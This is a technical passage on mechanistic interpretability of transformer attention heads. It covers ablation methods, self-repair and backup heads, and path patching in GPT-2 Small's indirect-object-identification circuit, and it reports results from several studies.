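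*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* shows how much fixed heads can differ in importance. In its translation models, each encoder layer had one learned head and seven heads whose patterns the researchers set before training. The English-to-German model scored 24.63 BLEU, compared with 25.02 when all eight heads were learned. For Vietnamese to English, which had much less training data, fixing the patterns raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16.

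The researchers then disabled one head at a time, in every encoder layer at once. The table gives the change in BLEU for English to German, with two sizes of decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation:

| Disabled head | Six decoder layers | One decoder layer |
|---|---|---|
| Current word | +0.12 | −0.15 |
| Previous word | −3.05 | −5.72 |
| Next word | −2.08 | −1.80 |
| Earlier context | −1.42 | −4.73 |
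| Later context | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| Whole sentence, favouring the start | +0.14 | −0.17 |
| Whole sentence, favouring the end | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Learned head | −0.58 | −2.22 |

All the patterns except the learned one ignore content completely, yet the effect of disabling them ranged from almost nothing to nearly six points. The previous-word head mattered more than the learned head with either decoder. The current-word head hardly mattered, perhaps because the residual stream already holds that word's vector at the same position.

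Another option is to replace a head's pattern with a uniform one. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes an experiment on how models recover from corrupted text, in which the selected heads attend equally to the current position and all earlier ones. This removes both dependence on content and any preference for particular positions. A previous-token head would lose its function even if its pattern had never depended on content, while a broad head with equal weights would be unaffected, so damage doesn't show that a head was selecting its sources by content. Replacing each head's pattern with its own average avoids this problem.

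Adler and colleagues replaced patterns and values with averages at the same time, at different stages of training in three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They used their mean-field prediction, which ignores word order, at positions with one of the 1,000 most common token types. For about the first hundred training steps, the replacement had almost no effect on the models' loss, even though that loss had already fallen quickly, by more than three nats. The replacement then began to raise the loss sharply around the time induction heads usually form, and its effect kept growing. In the early period, the heads evidently did nothing useful beyond their average behaviour. One would have to remove that average behaviour to find out whether it was useful.

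### Removing one part of the message

A more precise test than removing a whole head is to remove only certain directions from its message. If u_1, …, u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1, written as rows, the new message is:

z′_i = z_i − Σ_k (z_i · u_k) u_k

Adler and colleagues used this method to remove the position code from five heads in GPT-2 Small. They removed 20 directions that capture 88% of the variation in the heads' combined output, and did not change the position vectors in the token embeddings. The average loss rose by 0.0117 nats, which they report is 38 times the rise from removing the same directions from other layer-1 heads. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers. It rose by 0.016 for tokens that start a word and fell by 0.006 for tokens that continue one.

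The ratio of 38 makes the effect look more specific than it is, because Adler and colleagues chose the other heads for not writing the position code, so there was less to remove. Removing 20 random directions from the five heads is a fairer comparison, and it had about a tenth of the effect. But 20 random directions out of 768 contain on average only 2.6% of a message's squared length, so this control also removed less. The differences between types of token are better evidence that the model uses the code for something in particular, since general disruption would probably not affect numbers most and leave punctuation almost unchanged.

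The method also removes any constant that the heads write in those 20 directions. Replacing that part of the message with its average over all positions would keep the constant and remove only the code. Replacing it with a separate average for each position would have kept the code, so the researchers would have missed the effect.

It is also possible to keep the part of the message that a hypothesis predicts and remove everything else. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, did this for L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. They thought that when the model is about to repeat an earlier token, this head attends to that token and lowers its score. They tested the two halves of the hypothesis separately:

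- On the output side, they kept only the part of each source's contribution that lowers that source token's own score.
- On the attention side, they kept only the contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.

They measured how far each change moved the model's predictions from the original, and compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect on the prediction with its average:

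share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_mean

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Restricting the output side preserved 81.1% of the head's effect, restricting the attention side preserved 95.2%, and restricting both preserved 76.9%. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis, because little of the head's effect depended on the parts these restrictions removed.

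When a head's attention pattern ignores content, only its output needs testing. If a researcher thinks a previous-token head passes on the previous token's part of speech, they could keep the component of its output that can be predicted from part of speech and replace the rest with its average. If the model's predictions hardly change, the model doesn't need the rest of the output on the texts tested.

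### When other components compensate

A head can be important even if removing it does little damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer began to contribute more to the answer, partly making up for the loss. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

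Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect, called self-repair, after removing single heads. They compared the change in the right token's score with the change in the head's direct effect on it:

self-repair = Δ score − Δ direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

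Rescaling accounts for some of this, possibly 30% according to Rushing and Nanda. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head shortens the residual stream, so rescaling increases the remaining 14.5 by, say, 2%, to 14.79. The score falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output.

Other heads can also compensate. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small has three main heads that copy the right name into the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's score is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong one's, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads start doing the same job when the main heads are missing, and they compensate for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much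 damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Removing heads one at a time could therefore make both groups look unimportant. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any test that looks at each head separately in the intact model. They instead measure how much a head's importance grows once the main heads, S, are gone:

growth = effect of removing the head after S − effect of removing it from the intact model

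This method ranked the eight known backup heads well above most others, scoring 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60.

Some of the compensation comes from heads that suppress the answer less after other heads are removed. L10H7 lowers the score of a name that earlier heads promote, so removing those heads leaves it less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10.

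Ahmad and colleagues think this explains self-repair in general, whereas Rushing and Nanda had concluded that it probably has no single explanation. On their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the signal from a few important neurons and measured how much other units contributed to the answer. For 68 of 81 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of these had been working against it. On this view, the units were already opposing the signal before the ablation, which lifts their opposition rather than causing them to react to damage. The linear responses are good evidence that such units exist, but they come mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that other components might become active only after an ablation.

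Regardless of this dispute, the damage from removing a head can be much smaller than the head's contribution. It is less clear how often this happens with content-independent heads. The formula for self-repair suits late heads that act directly on the prediction. In the earlier "New York" example, a previous-token head added only 0.1 to the score directly but enabled an induction head to add 3. If removing the previous-token head lowers the score by 3.1, the formula gives −3.1 − (−0.1) = −3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it would mask any compensation by other heads.

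Several previous-token heads could also supply the same information before any head is removed. If an induction head needs input from at least one of two heads, it stops working only when both are removed. Xu avoided this problem by removing eight or nine previous-token heads together, but the result then applies to the group as a whole. Similarly, in pruning experiments on first-token heads, removing one rarely mattered, but removing many sometimes did serious harm.

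### The same damage from different messages

Even a large and reliable ablation effect isn't enough to determine what a head writes. In the "red" and "blue" model, reversing both a head's message and the direction its reader responds to leaves the head's effect unchanged. Zero ablation therefore does the same damage in both cases, even though the messages are opposite.

The translation results have the same limitation. Disabling the previous-word head cut the score by about three to six BLEU points, so the rest of the model depended on it. The loss doesn't show whether the head helped by linking adjectives to nouns, by joining the parts of split words, or in some other way.

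Carefully chosen resampling can narrow down which information the model uses from a head's output. When the previous token is "John", one could replace a previous-token head's output with its output after "Mary", and then with its output after "table". If only the "table" replacement hurts performance, the model uses the fact that the previous token was a name, but not which name it was. But each replacement reaches every later component at once, so the drop in performance alone doesn't show which of them used that information.

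## Path patching from the head to its readers

In path patching, the researcher replaces a head's output only where one chosen component reads it, and every other component still gets the original. If the model's answer changes, that component was using the head's output.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their study is still the classic example of tracing a previous-token head's output to a model's answer.

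### The procedure

The researcher starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt of the same length, which lacks something the task needs. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so there is no clear answer. The researcher also picks a sender, which is the head under study, and a reader, such as the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure then has four steps:

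1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its output from the corrupted prompt. Hold all other heads at their clean outputs, so that the change can't reach the reader through them. Record the input that the reader now gets.
3. Run the clean prompt once more. Give the reader the input recorded in step 2 and let everything after it respond normally.
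4. Measure how much the answer has changed.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed but not the MLPs, so the route from sender to reader can pass through MLPs. The result therefore doesn't show whether the reader uses the message directly or only after an MLP has changed it.

Wang and colleagues measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John". This difference averages 3.56 in GPT-2 Small, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They averaged each patching result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

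When the reader is a later head's key input, the effect is easy to write down. Suppose the sender is a perfect previous-token head, and ignore MLPs and rescaling. Let x and x′ be the residual streams on the clean and corrupted prompts. The patch changes the later head's key at position i by:

Δk_i = (x′_{i−1} − x_{i−1}) W_OV W_K

W_OV belongs to the sender and W_K to the later head. Composition scores use only these weights, whereas path patching also uses the vectors the model produces on real text. Patching changes the later head's attention score from position n by (q_n · Δk_i) / √d.

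For example, suppose an induction head at the second "John", the tenth token, gives "went" a score of 4 because the key at that position encodes "the previous token was John". If all nine other positions score 0, "went" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) ≈ 86% of the attention. After the patch, the key encodes "the previous token was Paul". If this change lowers the score to 0, "went" gets 10%.

### From "John went" to "Mary"

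Wang and colleagues began at the output layer and worked backwards. For each reader, they tested every earlier head as a possible sender, and the heads that mattered became the next readers. This is the part of the circuit that involves previous-token heads:

| Heads | Where they write | Where they mainly attend | What reads the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2H2 and L4H11 (previous-token heads) | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
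| L5H5 and L6H9 (induction heads) | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 (S-inhibition heads) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (name movers) | Final "to" | "Mary" | Output layer |

The name movers copy "Mary" into the prediction, and on average they give 59% of their attention to the right name. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject (S) of the sentence, "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the route from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

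The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name. Two of these, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend to "went" instead, because it followed "John" earlier. To find out how the induction heads recognise "went", Wang and colleagues patched earlier heads into their keys at that position. The lead fell mainly when they patched L2H2 and L4H11, which also had the highest previous-token scores in the model on random tokens. They found no important senders when they patched the induction heads' queries.

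A separate test shows roughly how much the two previous-token heads matter. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads in their circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The lead was then 2.28 without L2H2, 1.75 without L4H11 and 1.31 without either. With the circuit intact, the lead was about 3.1 in their main result, although the table that lists the three lower values implies 2.62. By either figure, removing both heads reduced the lead by at least half. This test removes everything the two heads write, so it doesn't isolate their effect through the induction heads.

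### What the pattern could not have supplied

On this sentence, L4H11 attends from "went" to "John", from "and" to "Mary", and from "store" to "the". Path patching showed that the head's output at "went" matters and that the induction heads use it in their keys. The attention pattern alone does not show that this output is especially useful.

The pattern also doesn't indicate the head's eventual effect on the output. L4H11 carries information about "John", which leads the model to predict "Mary". Someone who knew only that the head reads "John" might reasonably have guessed that it leads the model to predict "John".

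Nor does the pattern show what happens to the information next. Wang and colleagues gave the S-inhibition heads their outputs from altered sentences, so that the heads passed on misleading information about the repeated name, about its position, or about both:

| Information about the name | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
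| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are leads for the right name, so a negative number means that the model preferred the wrong one. A simple formula fits them fairly well:

lead ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. Position information has more than twice the effect of name information.

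Wang and colleagues then altered the outputs of the induction heads and the heads that attend directly to the first "John". Changing the position information lowered the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. So the previous-token head, L4H11, writes information about the name "John", the induction heads use it to find "went", and they pass on mostly the position of the first "John". L4H11's function here is to supply a tag that later heads can search for.

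A model can also solve this task without such a tag. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names. One layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. One head attended to the positions of the first two names even when all names had the same embedding, and its output promoted both names about equally. The other head's output favoured the right name over the wrong one. Knowing the task therefore isn't enough to tell what a positional head does either, and Adhikari had to examine the head's output to find out.

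### How much does the reader depend on this head?

Wang and colleagues changed one route and kept the rest. One can also do the reverse, keeping only the routes that a hypothesis names and corrupting all the others. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used this version to test the standard account of induction. They scored a hypothesis by how closely the patched model's loss on each token matched the original model's loss:

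share explained = 1 − (average change in loss with only the chosen routes intact) / (average change in loss with all routes through the induction heads corrupted)

The model had two attention layers, no MLPs and eight heads per layer. L0H0 gave almost all its attention to the previous token, and L1H5 and L1H6 were induction heads. In one test, the induction heads' keys depended on the text only through L0H0, while the keys' other inputs came from an unrelated text. This explained 53% of the induction heads' effect, so the previous-token head was important, but the keys also depended on other information.

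Some of it came from L0H6, which attends to several recent tokens. This lets the model match longer phrases, such as "A B" instead of only "B" after "A B C … A B". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed the keys and queries to use the three most recent tokens, which raised the share explained for the two together from 52.5% to 59.5%. They found that L1H5 tends to repeat tokens that often recur in text, whether or not the preceding token matches. Their final account of the keys, queries and values together explained 73.5%, compared with 28.2% for the simplest version.

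A high share doesn't prove that the other routes contribute nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that decide an output by majority vote. If there are five, any three determine the result, so a hypothesis that names only three explains 100%. Redundant previous-token heads could mislead a researcher in the same way.

### Choosing prompts for a fixed pattern

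As with resample ablation, patching a head with a fixed pattern has no effect unless the vectors the head reads change. The two prompts must therefore differ at a position the head reads, or at an earlier position in a way that changes a vector the head reads.

This is easy to get wrong, because a prompt can lose its answer without changing anything the head reads. Suppose the sender is a perfect previous-token head and the researcher wants to test its message at "went":

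| Change to the clean prompt | What happens to the message at "went" |
|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Kate" | Nothing, because the change comes later in the text |
| "store" becomes "park" | Nothing, for the same reason |
| "Mary" becomes "Alice" | Only context carried by the vector at "John" can change |
| First "John" becomes "Paul" | The name changes, but the message can still encode that it was a name |
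| First "John" becomes "dogs" | The message also loses the fact that the previous token was a name |

Wang and colleagues corrupted the sentence by changing all three names. Changing only the second "John" would have removed the repetition that the task depends on, but it would also have made every previous-token head look irrelevant at "went".

Swapping one name for another also limits what the experiment could detect, because it preserves the fact that "went" follows a name. The drop in the lead must therefore come from something more specific. *Weights Read and Write Features*, by contrast, traced much of L5H5's attention to that general fact. The two results are compatible, because an induction head could need both the general fact and the more specific information. The method in that paper didn't learn a separate component for "the token after John", which may be why it mostly found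 the general fact.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the same thing with numbers. After prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 Small puts 88.1% probability on another number. Adding random noise to the input of L5H6 lowered this to 82.5%, and adding noise to the input of L6H1 lowered it to 83.9%. Replacing the number with a different one left the probability at 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. The two heads probably help the model recognise that the token is a number, which swapping one number for another can't reveal.

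Heads that spread their attention over many words are harder to test because changing one word hardly changes the average they compute. At the tenth position, changing one word affects the output of a first-layer head that attends equally to all ten positions only a tenth as much as it affects a head that attends only to the changed word. Replacing many words at once, for example by swapping a passage about cooking for one about astronomy, gives a stronger test.

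Path patching cannot detect the effect of a head that reads only the first token if both prompts begin with the same token, because the head's output is then the same on both. The prompts Wang and colleagues used do begin with the same token, since each corrupted sentence keeps the template of the original. To test such a head, the researcher would have to set its output to zero along the path to the reader.

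If a head writes only position, the researcher can make the two prompts differ in position instead of words, for example by adding a sentence at the start of one and lining up the rest. In a similar test, Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings, which left the lead almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56. The heads were therefore not passing on the absolute position of "John".

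### Later revisions to the circuit

Wang and colleagues suspected from the result with longer openings that the "position" information was the distance between the two mentions of "John". The best-known revision came from Kissane and colleagues, who later found that the main factor is whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

The circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model made the two behave differently. The lead differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's normal lead. All four sets they list include L2H2, L4H11 or both, together with other heads. So the full model may compensate for lost previous-token information in ways that the circuit leaves out.

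Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, traced the same behaviour without corrupted prompts. They split each head's attention score into 64 parts, kept the few that mattered most and looked for earlier heads that wrote in the corresponding directions. L4H11 mostly used a single part to attend to the previous token, as one would expect if its attention depends little on content. They also found that L2H8, which attends to the verb and which Wang and colleagues hadn't discussed, contributes to L4H11's attention.

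When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads they found were in the original circuit, and they recovered 69% of the circuit's heads. They left out attention to the first token, on the grounds that heads usually attend there when they contribute nothing, so their analysis would miss a head that attends to the first token and does contribute something useful.

### Does the corrupted prompt decide the result?

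Ferrando and Voita object that patching is fragile because its results depend on which contrasting prompt a researcher picks. Their main example is a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. An earlier patching study replaced "32" with "01" in its contrasting prompt, but the model still has to produce a larger number after "01", since "00" would be wrong.

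Ferrando and Voita measured how much each head contributed to the residual stream with different contrasts. With "01", the heads that mattered for the original task mattered just as much for the contrast. With "00", the heads linked to choosing a larger number became less important. This is a good reason to doubt that "01" is a neutral comparison, but it is only indirect evidence about patching, because they used their own measure of importance and didn't repeat the patching experiments.

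They also found that previous-token heads were equally important on sentences like the one about Mary and John and on versions with three different names. They correctly concluded that these heads aren't specific to the task, and a head with a fixed pattern should be active on both kinds of sentence. But L4H11's output can be just as large after "Paul" as after "John", while only the output after "John" helps the induction heads find the earlier mention.

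Path patching results depend on the corrupted prompt, which is partly what makes the method useful. Each pair of prompts tests whether the reader uses the information that differs between the two prompts, so a result is incomplete unless the corrupted prompt is reported with it. One pair doesn't test everything the head writes, but several different pairs can show which part of the message matters.

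### Do different prompts use different circuits?

An average over many prompts can also hide differences between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every sentence that a model completed correctly. They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B on 15 sentence templates, with the names in both orders.

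Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each head that attends strongly to some token, it lists what every earlier component wrote in each direction that the head's QK circuit can read. It then removes the most influential of these contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the circuit's connections, and the process repeats further back. In GPT-2 Small, circuits had an average of 154 connections.

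Franco and colleagues compared two circuits, A and B, by the share of connections they had in common:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right answer came first or second in the opening clause. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of smaller groups, which followed the wording of the template.

The name mover L9H9 appeared in both of GPT-2 Small's groups but responded to different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer, "Kelly", is the second name. Four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L9H9 used that mark to find the name. When the right answer came first, L9H9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The overall signals it received in the two cases pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine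 similarity was negative).

The groups are good evidence that a single average circuit leaves something out. The descriptions are less certain because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had descriptions that passed a statistical test of fit. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and it follows only what makes heads attend. It can therefore miss output that a later head uses through its values, as the S-inhibition heads do with the induction heads' output.

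The position where L4H11's output is useful changes from one sentence to another, but this doesn't show that the head's function changes. In "When Mary and John went", the first "John" comes just before "went", while in "When John and Mary went" it comes just before "and". A researcher who patched only at "went" would find a strong effect in the first sentence and could miss it in the second.

Harder versions of the task suggest that models reuse parts of a circuit in new ways. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines prompts that mention the right answer two or three times. GPT-2 Small still used all the components of the original circuit, but an accurate account needed 10 or 20 extra connections from the additional mentions. The original circuit did better than the full model on these prompts because it let only the second mention of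 the subject reach the heads that detect repetition, so the extra mentions of the right answer couldn't interfere with them. A circuit can therefore succeed on new prompts for a reason that doesn't apply to the model.

### Repairing an answer and transferring a computation

Path patching usually shows that breaking a route harms an answer. A stronger test is to move a head's output into another prompt and check whether it has the specific effect that the proposed function predicts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads this way in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

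The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal harmed performance on one kind of task more than on the others. After removing such a head, Quirke restored its original output either while the model read the prompt or while it produced the answer. Finally, Quirke moved the head's output to a prompt that required a different operation. Quirke ran this last test with its full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

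In Qwen, L0H0 looked like a good candidate for a head that signals whether to add or subtract times. Restoring its output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% while the model answered. When Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. The equivalent rise was 1.338 when both prompts required the same operation, so the head was evidently carrying general information about the other prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

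Moving the output of other heads to another prompt had almost no effect. For L0H5 in Llama and L25H12 in Mistral, it changed the log-probability by only 0.001, even though restoring the output repaired essentially all the damage from removing the head. Repair is weak evidence of function because restoring a head's output everywhere always undoes its removal, whatever the output encodes. Restoring it at only some positions shows where the output matters, but not what it encodes.

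Some heads may still carry a reusable instruction despite these failures. In a check on Qwen, Quirke added a vector already known to encode a task. The vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly required the opposite. The method might miss an instruction that conflicts with the prompt. Quirke also chose heads by how much removing them hurt performance, not by their attention patterns, so the study doesn't directly test content-independent heads.

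The objection is also weaker against the account of L4H11, which doesn't involve an instruction. In that account, the head supplies information about a token and the induction heads do the matching. A later stage of the circuit has passed one test of the kind Quirke recommends. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the names had swapped roles, the model's preference reversed, from 3.55 to −3.16. Their versions with unrelated names helped separate the effect of position from that of the name.

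*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a similar test for the previous-token information. It changes a small part of the residual stream at "went" just after layer 4, when the information is present but no later head has read it. If that part holds the previous token, changing it from "John" to "Mary" should make the induction heads attend to "and", the token after "Mary". The name movers should then attend less to "Mary", and the lead of "Mary" should fall. One layer later, the same change would affect only L6H9, because L5H5 would already have read the original.
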